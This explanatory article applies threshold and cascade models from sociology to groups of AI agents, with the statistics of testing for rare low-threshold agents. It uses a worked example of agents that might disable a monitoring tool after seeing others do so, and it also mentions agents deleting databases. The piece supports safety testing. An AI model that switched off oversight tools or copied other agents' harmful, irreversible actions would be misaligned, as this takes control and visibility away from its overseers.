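# How many tests it takes to find the rare AI agents that could start a cascade

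## Threshold models and why the earliest movers matter

A threshold model describes mathematically how a group comes to act, or fails to act, when each member watches the others. Each member has two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, and a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must already be acting before that member acts too. Social scientists have applied these models to riots, strikes, the spread of new technologies and the fall of governments. The same models can describe groups of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with software tools and may read one another's messages. If some agents would copy a harmful action once enough others had taken it, the outcome for the whole group may depend on the small number that would act when few or no others had.

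The standard version of the model comes from sociology. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses riots as its running example and traces thresholds to costs and benefits. The risk of arrest falls as a crowd grows, and people differ in how much safety they want before joining and how much they would gain by joining. Granovetter calls someone with a threshold of zero, who will riot even when nobody else does, an instigator. He gives people who would never join a threshold of 100 percent.

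The threshold distribution, F(x), is the share of the group whose threshold is at most x. A cascade is a chain in which each person's action brings others past their thresholds, and its size is the final number of people acting.

### Two crowds of 100

Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people milling around in a square. One has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One person is now rioting, so the person with threshold 1 joins. Two are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

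If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window. But everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting before joining, so the riot ends with one rioter.

The thresholds add up to 4,950 in the first crowd and 4,951 in the second, so the averages are 49.5 and 49.51. Someone surveying the average willingness to riot could not tell the crowds apart. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would nevertheless report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

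Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) imagine a group in which every member has a threshold of one. Its members are far more willing to act than Granovetter's first crowd, but none of them ever does, because each is waiting for someone else to go first.

Both crowds include the instigator, and removing a different person stopped the riot. Counting instigators is therefore not enough, and a wider term is useful. A low-threshold agent is one that needs no more than a stated small share of the others to be acting before it acts, so all instigators qualify. The share has to be stated because the number of low-threshold agents depends on it.

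### Reading the final number off F(x)

Nobody needs to follow a crowd person by person to find out where it stops. Suppose that 60 percent of a crowd is rioting at some moment. At the next moment the rioters will be exactly those people whose thresholds are 60 percent or less, and F(60%) is their share. If r(t) is the share acting at step t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process starts at r = 0 and stops at the first share r where F(r) = r, because every later step returns the same share. On a graph, this is the first point where the curve y = F(x) meets the diagonal y = x.

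In a group of 100 a percentage and a head count are the same figure, so the two crowds can go side by side:

| Number already rioting | People with a threshold at or below that number, first crowd | The same, second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first crowd, the right-hand number stays ahead of the left-hand one until both reach 100. (The exact condition for a full cascade generalizes this observation.) In the second crowd, the two numbers are already equal at 1, so the process stops there. They are equal again at 100, so a full riot would also sustain itself if the crowd could reach it. If one more person rioted for any reason, two people would be acting, both people with threshold 2 would join, and the rest would follow.

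The assumption that nobody has acted at the start is therefore a substantive part of the model. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts Granovetter with the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who worked on the same class of models in the 1970s. Schelling solved for all the levels of participation at which a group could settle and stressed that there may be several. Granovetter asked which level the group reaches when it starts with nobody acting, and found that this level can change sharply when the make-up of the group barely changes.

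Granovetter also found a similar jump in a group of 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 25. He varied only the standard deviation. As it rises, the final number of rioters increases gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2.

Under his formula, a standard deviation of 12, just below that point, puts about 1.9 percent of the distribution at or below zero, and the riot stops at around 4 percent of the crowd. Raising the standard deviation to 12.5 puts about 2.3 percent at or below zero, and practically everyone riots. The wider spread shifts other thresholds as well, so the extra instigators are not the only cause of the difference. Still, a tester who wanted to tell these two populations apart would have to measure the low end of the distribution to within a fraction of a percentage point.

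The simple model also assumes that everyone sees everyone else and weighs them all equally. Granovetter and his co-workers simulated crowds in which friends counted for more than strangers. For most of the settings they tried, the first crowd's most common result was one rioter instead of a full riot. The second crowd's result hardly changed, and it rarely had more than five or ten rioters. F(x) is therefore necessary but not sufficient for predicting what a real group will do.

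### Why thresholds are hard to observe before the event

A person with threshold 1 and a person with threshold 99 behave the same way while nobody is acting. Only instigators reveal their thresholds in a quiet crowd. Everyone else's threshold describes what they would do in situations that have not yet occurred, which is why Granovetter calls thresholds difficult to measure with confidence in advance.

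People may also have reasons to hide their preferences. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprised nearly everyone at the time. He distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the one they express in public, and calls a gap between the two preference falsification. In his model, each citizen weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of pretending. While the opposition looks small, siding with it is risky, and many people who dislike the government still support it in public. As the opposition's expected share grows, one group of citizens after another switches sides.

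Two of Kuran's worked cases describe societies that look the same from the outside. In both, public opposition is stable at zero. In one, no change in what people expect of each other could start a revolution. In the other, support for the government would collapse completely if people came to believe that a little over 20 percent of the public sided with the opposition.

His main historical example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolt from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive it. Ordinary citizens had even less information, since they knew only their own views and perhaps those of family and close friends. Nobody had much reason to pay for a poll that would mostly benefit others. Kuran later argued in *Now out of Never*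 (1991) that the same was true in Eastern Europe, where people who hid their hostility to communist governments had misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising.

Kuran himself points out a weakness in this evidence. After a revolution succeeds, it is safer for people to claim they turned against the old order early, so testimony gathered afterwards will exaggerate how much hidden opposition there was. The history is much stronger evidence that outward calm is a poor guide to thresholds than it is for any estimate of how low they were.

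Researchers can try to predict people's thresholds from other information about them. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how a woman's background related to when she adopted relative to others, then predicted what would happen in the other five. The threshold model predicted far better than ordinary methods when background explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when it explained less than half. Granovetter was cautious about even that success, because nobody could have measured some of the background variables before the period began.

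An AI agent's threshold can go unnoticed even if the agent has nothing to hide. An agent that would act after seeing two others act, but has never seen even one do so, has not yet been in the situation that would make it act. Testers have an advantage over observers of Iran because they can choose what an AI system sees and run it as often as their budget allows. They still have to decide what to run and how many times.

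### Agents, power and confidence bounds

A thousand AI agents may all run on the same model, so "agent" here means one model placed in one context and run once. The context is everything the agent is given before it acts: its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever set it up), its task, its tools, its history and any messages from others. Two copies of one model with different tasks are therefore two agents, and their thresholds may differ.

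Granovetter had much the same view of people. A riot threshold, he wrote, is not a number that somebody carries from one riot to the next, because it depends on the costs and benefits in the situation at hand. Two runs in an identical context also count as two agents, since language models usually pick their words with an element of chance and may act in one run and not in the other. (For that reason a threshold is often better treated as a probability of acting than as a sharp line.)

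A deployment is then a random draw from a large population of possible agents, so its mix of thresholds depends partly on luck. Granovetter worked out the effect for crowds. Suppose that 1 percent of a city's people have threshold 0 (the instigators), 1 percent have threshold 1, and so on up to 99, and that a crowd is 100 of these people chosen at random. The chance that the crowd contains no instigator is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance that it contains exactly one instigator and nobody with threshold 1 is about 0.14. Everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's distribution exactly, but in about half of random crowds at most one person does, so one quiet crowd is weak evidence about how the next will behave.

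Tests are also draws from the population, and statisticians have two standard ideas for describing what a set of draws can establish. The first is power, the probability that a test will detect something of a given size if it is there. Suppose that one in every hundred light bulbs from a factory is defective. An inspector who tries 50 bulbs has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one bad one. With 300 bulbs, the chance is about 95 percent. An inspector who tries only 50 will therefore find no bad bulbs more often than not, even though the factory produces them.

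A confidence bound works in the other direction, from the test result back to the factory's defect rate. Say the inspector tries 300 bulbs and finds three bad ones. The observed rate is 1 percent, but a factory with a higher rate could have produced the same result by luck. If the true rate were above about 2.6 percent, a sample of 300 would contain three or fewer bad bulbs less than 5 percent of the time. The inspector can therefore report 2.6 percent as an upper bound at 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent describes the method, which gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95 percent of inspections.

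Testing for instigators has the same problem as testing for bad bulbs. If 1 percent of possible agents are instigators, 50 independent tests will miss all of them about 60 percent of the time. A deployment of 100 agents drawn from the same population is a larger sample, and it will contain at least one instigator about 63 percent of the time, even if the tests found none.

Suppose an operator will deploy N agents together after n independent tests. How large must n be for the tests to show that the N agents will include too few low-threshold agents to start a cascade?

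## How many low-threshold agents a cascade needs

The required number, r, is the minimum number of low-threshold agents needed for a large cascade to start. A tester cannot determine r from those agents alone, because it also depends on how everyone else responds once somebody has acted. One instigator set off a full riot in the first of Granovetter's crowds but nobody joined in the second, although the two crowds differed by one person.

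### The condition for everyone to act

Take a group of N agents who all see one another, and state each threshold as a number of agents. Everyone ends up acting if and only if this holds at every level L from 0 to N − 1:

more than L agents have thresholds of at most L.

When L agents are acting and more than L agents have thresholds of at most L, at least one of those agents has not acted yet and will now join. This condition fails at level six, for example, if only six agents have thresholds of six or less. The number acting can then never pass six, because a seventh agent would also need a threshold of six or less.

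The condition at level 0 requires an instigator. At level 1 it requires two agents with thresholds of 0 or 1, at level 2 three agents with thresholds of 2 or less, and so on. To reach k agents, a cascade only has to meet the condition at levels 0 to k − 1, so thresholds above k − 1 make no difference.

Fontanari (2026) points out in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* that a large supply of willing agents does not guarantee a cascade. Their thresholds also have to be spaced so that some agent is ready to join at every stage. In a group of one instigator and 99 agents with threshold 2, a tester who defined "low" as two or less would count all 100 as low-threshold agents. But the cascade would stop at the instigator, because each of the others joins only after two agents have acted.

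### Random groups usually stall

In Granovetter's random crowds of 100, each person's threshold is drawn independently and is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. About half of these crowds end with at most one person acting, and everybody acts in about 2.7% of them.

Mathematicians have answered an equivalent question about parking, in which n cars enter a one-way street with n spots. Each driver goes to a preferred spot and, if it is taken, parks in the next free one. In *Probabilistic Parking Functions*, Durmić, Han and colleagues (2022) state that all the cars will fit exactly when, for every i from 1 to n, at least i drivers prefer one of the first i spots. A list of preferences that meets this condition is called a parking function. If an agent with threshold k corresponds to a driver who prefers spot k + 1, a full cascade requires the same condition.

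An argument credited to Henry Pollak counts the parking functions. Add one extra spot and bend the street into a circle, so that drivers who find a spot taken can keep going round. All n cars now park, and one of the n + 1 spots stays empty. There are (n + 1)^n possible lists of preferences. No spot on a circle is special, so each one stays empty in an equal share of the lists, which is (n + 1)^(n−1) of them. The lists that leave the extra spot empty are the ones in which every car would have fitted on the original street. Since there are n^n possible lists for that street, the probability that a random list works is

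(n + 1)^(n−1) / n^n.

For n = 100, this chance is about 2.7 percent. For large n, it is close to e/n, where e is about 2.718, so for a group of 1,000 it is about 0.27 percent.

Most failures occur in groups that have an instigator. While 37 percent of groups have none, in roughly another 61 percent at least one agent starts, but the cascade stops because too few agents are acting to meet any remaining agent's threshold. The probability of stopping at each size is found by applying the parking formula to smaller groups and multiplying by the chance that nobody else joins. About 76 percent of groups stop with fewer than ten agents acting, and about 22 percent stop with between 10 and 98.

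A 2.7 percent chance of a full cascade in one group becomes a much larger overall risk for an operator who deploys many groups. With 50 independent groups of 100 agents, the chance of at least one full cascade would be about 74 percent. Granovetter made a similar point about cities. If each incident has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, a city with ten incidents has only a 35 percent chance of avoiding one.

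*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) gives every group exactly one instigator and draws the other agents' thresholds from 1 to N, the group size. A full cascade then has probability 1/N, or 1 percent in a group of 100. That is lower than 2.7 percent, despite the guaranteed instigator, because an agent with threshold N can never act. It would have to see N others acting, and there are only N − 1. About 63 percent of groups contain at least one such agent. The average final size is about 12 agents in a group of 100 and about 125 in a group of 10,000, so the share of the group that acts falls as the group grows.

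### The density of thresholds near zero

Uniform thresholds are a borderline case. When one agent in a group of N acts, the share acting rises from zero to 1/N. On average, this meets the thresholds of about N × F(1/N) others, where F(x) is the share of agents with thresholds at or below x. For uniform thresholds that number is one, so each agent that acts brings in about one more, and the chain is as likely to shrink as to grow. The chain tends to grow if more thresholds are near zero, because each agent then brings in more than one other, and it tends to die out if fewer are.

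Fontanari varied this density by setting F(x) = x^α, where a smaller α means more low thresholds. In an infinitely large population with a single instigator, everyone eventually acts if α is below 1, and the share acting is zero if α is above 1. In a finite group of size N, the change is gradual and happens over a range of α that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

When low thresholds are scarce in the population, an unlucky draw can still produce a large cascade, but the chance falls quickly as the group grows. When α = 2, only 1 percent of agents have thresholds in the lowest tenth of the range. Fontanari's formula for rare cascades implies that, in this case, the probability of a cascade reaching nearly everybody falls by about a quarter with each agent added. The most likely way for such a cascade to happen is for the sampled thresholds to look uniformly distributed by chance, which takes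 many coincidences. The calculation assumes that thresholds are independent. If many agents run on one model and share a disposition, a single coincidence could affect them all.

### Where a bell-shaped group gets stuck

Granovetter found that when thresholds are normally distributed with an average of 25, the size of the riot jumps at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Below that value, the curve F(x) crosses the diagonal at a low point, and the riot stops there. As the standard deviation rises, the low end of the curve lifts until it only touches the diagonal, with the same height and slope at the point of contact. Solving for those two conditions gives a standard deviation of 12.22, which agrees with Granovetter's figure, and a contact point at 6.2 rioters.

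*A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes 12.2 as the spread at which a single instigator can bring in everybody else, but a normal distribution with that spread puts about two people in 100 at or below zero. Those two start the riot without difficulty. It stalls, or nearly stalls, when about six people are acting, because few people have thresholds just above that. A tester who measured only the share of instigators would miss this shortage, which decides whether the riot keeps growing.

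The jump is also much sharper in the model than it would be in a real crowd. Raising the standard deviation of thresholds from 12 to 12.5 adds, on average, less than one person with a threshold of six or less. But if the 100 people are a random sample, the number of such people has a standard deviation of about 2.4 from crowd to crowd, so chance differences in who turns up would often outweigh the difference between the two populations. Granovetter's curve describes a crowd that matches its distribution exactly. For a sampled group near the critical point, one could predict only the probability of a large cascade.

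### When each agent sees only some of the others

AI agents in a large deployment may read messages from a few neighbours and know nothing about the rest. In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts adapted Granovetter's model to networks of this kind. In his version, an agent's threshold is the share of its neighbours that must act before it does. An agent with k neighbours will act after one of them does if its threshold is at most 1/k. Watts called such agents vulnerable. *Computational Human Dynamics (2019)* explains that he distinguished them from innovators, which have a threshold of zero and act spontaneously.

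The probability that an agent with k neighbours can be moved by one of them is F(1/k), counting innovators as well. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, use this to write Watts's cascade condition as

κ = (1/z) × Σ k(k − 1) p_k F(1/k) > 1,

where p_k is the share of agents with k neighbours, z is the average number of neighbours, and the sum runs over all values of k from 2 upwards.

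The formula comes from following a random link away from an agent that has just acted. The agent at the other end has k neighbours with probability k p_k / z, since well-connected agents sit at the end of more links. It acts with probability F(1/k), and if it does, it can influence its k − 1 other neighbours. Multiplying these three quantities and summing over all k gives κ, the average number of new links along which the chain can spread for each link followed. A chain started by one agent usually dies out when κ is below 1, but has some chance of spreading through a substantial part of the network when κ is above 1.

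If every agent has the same number of neighbours, k, then κ simplifies to (k − 1) × F(1/k). The table shows the results for three network sizes and three threshold distributions. In the second column, "one-neighbour agents" are those that act when a single neighbour does.

| Neighbours per agent | Share of one-neighbour agents above which κ exceeds 1 | κ if F(x) = x | κ if F(x) = √x | κ if F(x) = x² |
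|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 11.1% | 0.90 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.99 | 9.90 | 0.01 |

If each agent has four neighbours, a cascade needs more than a third of agents to act when one of their four neighbours does. That share is large enough to estimate with a modest number of tests. If each agent has 100 neighbours, just over 1 percent of agents is enough, but they must act when only one of their 100 neighbours does. The more neighbours each agent has, the lower the thresholds a tester has to look for.

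Adding connections lets an agent that acts reach more others, but it also makes each of them harder to move because one neighbour is a smaller share of what it sees. The last three columns show that either effect can be stronger. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal found that the outcome in highly connected networks depends on the density of thresholds near zero, with the same dividing line at α = 1 that Fontanari found for groups in which everyone sees everyone. Giving agents a shared message board could therefore make a cascade more or less likely, depending on a part of F(x) that ordinary testing seldom covers.

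The condition shows whether one agent could start a large cascade, but not how probable the cascade is or how far it would go. The first agent must also be connected to a large cluster of vulnerable agents. The derivation assumes that an agent's neighbours are rarely connected to each other, which poorly describes agents working in teams. According to *Coevolution spreading in complex networks (2019)*, large cascades occur more easily on networks where an agent's neighbours are often connected to each other.

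### Many agents acting at once

A κ below 1 offers little protection if enough agents act at the same time. Whitney (2009), in *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule*, simulated random networks of 4,500 nodes and switched on a randomly chosen set of them to see whether the rest would switch on too. In one case the nodes had 11.5 neighbours on average, and each needed a quarter of its neighbours to be active before it would switch on.

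Only nodes with four or fewer neighbours could respond to a single active neighbour, and they make up about 1 percent of nodes in a network like this. Watts's formula gives a κ of about 0.009, so one active node would almost never start a cascade. But with about 215 active nodes, or 4.8 percent of the network, nearly the whole network followed in perhaps 20 percent of attempts. As the starting set grew around that size, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent over a range typically no wider than about 10 percent of the critical number.

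Whitney also found that the critical number grew with the size of the network. For a tester, this affects how risk changes with the size of a deployment. A larger deployment is more likely to contain at least one instigator, so it is more dangerous if one is enough to start a cascade. But if a fixed share of the agents must start, a larger deployment needs more instigators and is less likely to have an unusually high share of them by chance.

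Near the boundary of Watts's region, the position of the vulnerable nodes mattered as well as their number. As many as 20 percent of nodes could be vulnerable without making large cascades likely, because almost all of them were isolated from one another. A large cascade still occurred occasionally, when the starting node touched a small cluster of vulnerable nodes that together activated a more resistant neighbour, which then activated another cluster.

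Some of Whitney's cascades shrank for several steps and nearly died out before growing to cover the network. A drop in activity among a group of agents therefore might not mean that a cascade is over.

### Do the earliest movers decide the outcome?

In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) found that large cascades depended on a critical mass of easily influenced people under most of the conditions they simulated. They were using the computer simulations to test a rival idea, popular in marketing, that a minority of people with exceptional influence over their peers shape public opinion.

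*The Power of Being Influenced*, a Science News article, reported that ideas from influential people did spread much further than ideas from average people in a few of the simulated networks. The researchers thought such networks were uncommon and unlikely to resemble the real world.

Watts and Dodds's result challenges the importance of low thresholds less than it first appears to, because an influential person is someone many others watch, not necessarily someone willing to act first. Easily influenced people are the ones with low thresholds. The result does count against searching only for instigators. Almost any initial action may spread if many agents are easily influenced, including one caused by a software fault or an outsider, but a determined instigator may end up acting alone if very few are.

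Susanne Lohmann raised a different difficulty in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), a study of the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig that preceded the fall of East Germany's communist government. She argued that people draw conclusions from who is protesting. Known extremists would protest under almost any government, so onlookers learn little from their presence. When moderates turn out, onlookers have more reason to think something is seriously wrong. On this view, three moderates could have more effect than ten extremists, and a threshold stated only as a number of people would not account for this.

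How much this matters depends on why people follow. In Granovetter's riot, a larger crowd lowers each member's risk of arrest, and extremists add to that safety as much as anyone else does. Lohmann's argument also requires onlookers to recognize an extremist, but an AI agent reading another agent's message may know nothing about how the sender usually behaves.

Where followers can tell the difference, the model can give some actors more weight than others, as Granovetter did for friends and strangers. The effect on r would then depend on who the instigators are. If other agents discount them, it would take more of them to start a cascade. An agent's response in a test may therefore depend on which other agents it sees acting, as well as on how many.

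### What sets the required number

In a group where everyone sees everyone, r follows directly from the condition for a full cascade. Let "low-threshold" mean a threshold of at most s, and let M(L) be the number of other agents whose thresholds are at most L. A cascade can pass level L only if r + M(L) is greater than L. The required number is therefore the largest value of

L + 1 − M(L)

over all levels from s up to one below the size of cascade that the operator wants to prevent.

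Suppose a group has some low-threshold agents, plus one agent with threshold 5, one with threshold 6, and so on. None of the agents in that series will act until five others are acting, so r is 5. The five low-threshold agents must also start acting without the others, which they will if their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but not if they are all 4. A large cascade therefore needs at least r low-threshold agents, but r may not be enough.

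Granovetter's crowds with bell-shaped threshold distributions show how much r can change while the average stays the same. In the table below, the average threshold is always 25, and the thresholds of the 100 people in the crowd match the distribution exactly. The last column gives the number of people who would have to join the crowd and riot unconditionally to push it past the point where it stalls.

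| Standard deviation of thresholds | People with thresholds at or below zero | Level with the largest shortfall | Extra instigators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | fewer than 0.1 | about 15 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.6 | about 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 1.9 | about 6 | 1 |
| 12.5 | 2.3 | none | 0 |

At a standard deviation of 5, it takes 13 extra instigators to set off the crowd, because hardly anyone is willing to join a small riot, while at a standard deviation of 12 it takes only one.

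Agents that would never act raise the number further. Wiedermann and colleagues revised Granovetter's model to include them by dividing the population into A individuals who certainly act, C who might, and a remainder who never will. If R(t) is the number acting at step t, then

R(t + 1) = A + C × F(R(t)).

With a standard deviation of 12.5, the 100-person crowd riots without extra instigators. If 20 randomly chosen members would never riot, the crowd needs two extra instigators by the same calculation. The riot can then spread to most of the remaining 80, so r has to refer to a stated cascade size, which may be smaller than the whole crowd.

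An operator who knows nothing about how ordinary agents respond to one another has little basis for assuming that r is more than 1. Evidence that ordinary agents stay inactive when they see two, five or ten others acting would support a higher r, and the benefit could be large. If 1 percent of possible agents are low-threshold agents, 100 drawn independently have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one, but only about an 8 percent chance of including at least three and a 0.3 percent chance of including at least five.

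## Measuring the threshold of a language-model agent

A tester can show an agent a situation in which two, five or ten others are acting and see whether it joins in. But the same model in the same context may join in on one run and stay out on the next, so no fixed number of others reliably makes it join.

The tester can still measure how often the agent acts at a given exposure, which is the share of other agents it sees acting. The agent's join probability is the share of runs at that exposure in which it acts. A curve of join probability against exposure takes the place of the threshold.

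### Adding noise to a threshold

Macy and Evtushenko proposed a curve of this kind for people. They found it odd that nearly all threshold models assumed people would know the exact moment to act and would wait forever until it came. In their version, a person with threshold T, who sees L percent of the group acting, acts with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))).

The probability is 50 percent when L equals T. m controls how steeply the probability rises around that point, and a very large m gives Granovetter's fixed threshold. Most of the simulations used m = 0.2, which makes people deviate from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time on average, mostly when L is close to T. Others used a noisier setting, m = 0.1.

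| Threshold | Chance of acting when nobody else is (m = 0.2) | Chance when 10% are acting (m = 0.2) | Chance when nobody else is (m = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9% | 50% | 26.9% |
| 25% | 0.67% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 0.0045% | 0.034% | 0.67% |

Everybody now has some chance of acting alone, so instigators are no longer a separate group that a tester could count. The chance depends heavily on m. Someone with a threshold of 50 percent is about 150 times more likely to act alone at the noisier setting than at the other.

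### Why noise made crowds more predictable

Randomness in individual behavior can make a crowd's behavior easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko tested this by drawing 100 random crowds of 100 people from Granovetter's bell-shaped distribution of thresholds at its tipping point, a standard deviation of 12.2. With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With individual randomness set to m = 0.2, the crowds converged on full participation within about 25 steps.

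With fixed thresholds, a riot of six people stops for good if the next-lowest threshold is nine. If there is noise in people's decisions, the person with threshold nine will probably act at some point anyway, and the crowd can continue. To check that the randomness was responsible and not the smooth shape of the curve, Macy and Evtushenko gave people sharp thresholds that they disobeyed 3 percent of the time, and the crowds still got past the gaps.

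In the formula, noise averaged over a crowd has the same effect as a wider spread of thresholds. Setting m to 0.2 raises the effective standard deviation from 12.2 to about 15.2, and the share of people who would act alone at a given step from about 2 percent to about 5 percent. Until nearly everyone is acting, the average number willing to act exceeds the number already acting by about four or more. A tester who estimated the thresholds correctly but ignored the noise would place this crowd on the edge of a full cascade, when it is well past that point.

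### Acting alone by chance

Noise can also start cascades in groups that have too few instigators. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation, in which someone with a threshold above zero acts anyway and others follow. They varied the average and standard deviation of the thresholds over a wide range and found many groups in which noise produced cascades that would not have happened with fixed thresholds. They found no group in which noise stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

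Noise had stronger effects in larger groups. Macy and Evtushenko varied the group size while keeping the thresholds at the same percentages of the group. In groups of 10, the share acting after 100 steps still had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points with noise, compared with 27 points with fixed thresholds. In groups of 1,000, everyone was acting within 10 steps with noise, while average participation with fixed thresholds was 26 percent. They explain that the thresholds in larger groups match the population's more closely, and that larger groups contain more people who might act by chance.

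This will not hold for every group. Suppose every member has a threshold of exactly 25 percent and m is 0.2. At any time, a little under 1 percent of the group is usually acting by chance, and a full cascade becomes likely only if that share passes about 17 percent. In a group of 10, two people acting at once are enough, which should happen within a few hundred steps. A group of 1,000 would need about 170, but usually only about eight are acting by chance. The larger group is much safer here, for the same reason that Whitney's larger networks needed more starting nodes.

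The chance that at least one agent will act alone depends on how many decisions each agent makes, as well as on how many agents there are. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of acting alone at each decision. Over 1,000 independent decisions, its chance of acting at least once is about 1 percent. If 100 such agents each make 1,000 decisions, the chance that at least one will act is about 63 percent. A tester who ran a single decision 1,000 times would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing the agent act.

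A join probability therefore needs a stated period, such as one decision or one complete task. Calculating the probability for a complete task from the probability for a single decision can mislead, because an agent's history may affect what it does next. An agent that has declined to join 500 times, or failed at its task 500 times, has a record of doing so, which could change its next decision. Running complete tasks captures these effects, but each test takes longer.

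In Macy and Evtushenko's model, people can stop acting, since otherwise everyone would act if the simulation ran long enough. This assumption fits some of an AI agent's actions better than others. An agent can withdraw support for a proposal, but it may be unable to restore a database it has deleted. If the action is irreversible, the number of agents that have acted cannot fall.

### How to measure a join curve

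Suppose an operator runs 100 agents that maintain software and wants to know whether they would switch off a monitoring tool after seeing other agents do so. The tester first fixes a context and decides what counts as acting. Here, that could be issuing a command that disables the tool at any time during the task. An agent that only discusses disabling the tool would not count. The rule needs care because a few false positives can outnumber the real cases when those are rare.

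The tester then varies only how many of the 99 other agents have reportedly disabled the tool. Sensible values might be 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50, with most of the runs at the low end. Testing only 25 and 50 would show little about which agents might start a cascade.

The tester has to randomize details that should not matter in each run, including which agents have acted, the order in which they appear and the wording of the report. Otherwise the tester may measure a reaction to one of these details. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked models to choose between two opinions. The models strongly preferred an opinion called "yes" to one called "no", whatever the others had chosen. When the team used the letters k and z instead, a much smaller preference remained, which they removed by swapping the letters at random.

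Repeated runs at the same exposure give an estimate of the probability that the agent joins. If the true probability is 50 percent, an estimate from 200 runs has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to draw the middle of the curve. The low end needs far more runs, because if the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a set of 200 runs will contain no joins about 82 percent of the time.

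The runs should also use the same temperature as the deployment. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. If a model chooses between two single-word answers and picks one of them 1 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, it will pick that answer about once in 10 billion times at 0.2. Testers sometimes lower the temperature to get repeatable answers, but this could hide the behavior they are looking for.

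Fitting a formula such as Macy and Evtushenko's to the results gives an estimate of T and m, but the fitted curve is an unreliable guide to the chance of acting alone. For example, their curve with a threshold of 25 percent and m = 0.2 never differs by more than 2 percentage points from a curve based on the normal distribution that has the same threshold and is equally steep there. A few hundred runs at each exposure would hardly distinguish the two. Yet at zero exposure their curve gives a 0.67 percent chance of acting, while the normal curve gives 0.09 percent. Only runs at or near zero exposure can show which is closer to the truth.

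The last step is to define "low-threshold". One option is to apply the label to any context in which the agent acts in at least half of the runs when, say, 2 percent of the others are acting. This would exclude a context in which the agent has a 10 percent chance of acting, even though ten agents placed in it would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one that acts.

It is safer to count each run as a separate agent. Each run at 2 percent exposure then either produces a low-threshold agent or does not. The tail probability, p, is the join probability at that exposure, averaged over all the contexts the deployment might contain. An average of 1 percent could mean that one context in a hundred always leads to action, or that every context has a 1 percent chance of doing so, and the tests should be divided up differently in each case.

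### The majority-following curve

De Marzo and colleagues measured a curve of this kind for ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, the newest from June 2024. Each agent saw a list of the other agents, identified by random strings of characters, with the opinion each one supported. It then had to reply with the opinion it would support. The instructions did not mention agreement, and the two opinions were meaningless letters.

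Let d be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent chose the first opinion with a probability of roughly

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βd)],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β is a number they call the majority force. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it sides with the majority. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo fitted the formula poorly, since it sometimes went against small majorities.

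This formula is algebraically equivalent to Macy and Evtushenko's curve with a threshold of 50 percent and m = 0.04β, so a β of 5 corresponds to m = 0.2. Under the formula, the probability that an agent will choose an opinion nobody else holds is 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is about 12 percent when β is 1, 1.8 percent when it is 2 and 0.0045 percent when it is 5.

A group settles on a shared opinion only if β is above 1. It reaches complete agreement in a reasonable time only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

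For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo and colleagues found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia again report limits above 1,000 for advanced models in the version published in *Science Advances*, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

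The experimenters swapped the two letters at random, so neither opinion could have an advantage and the curve had to be symmetrical. The threshold of 50 percent is therefore a result of the experiment's design rather than a finding about the models. Disabling a monitoring tool and leaving it alone are not interchangeable in this way, so a tester looking for low thresholds needs to know how strongly a model favors one over the other.

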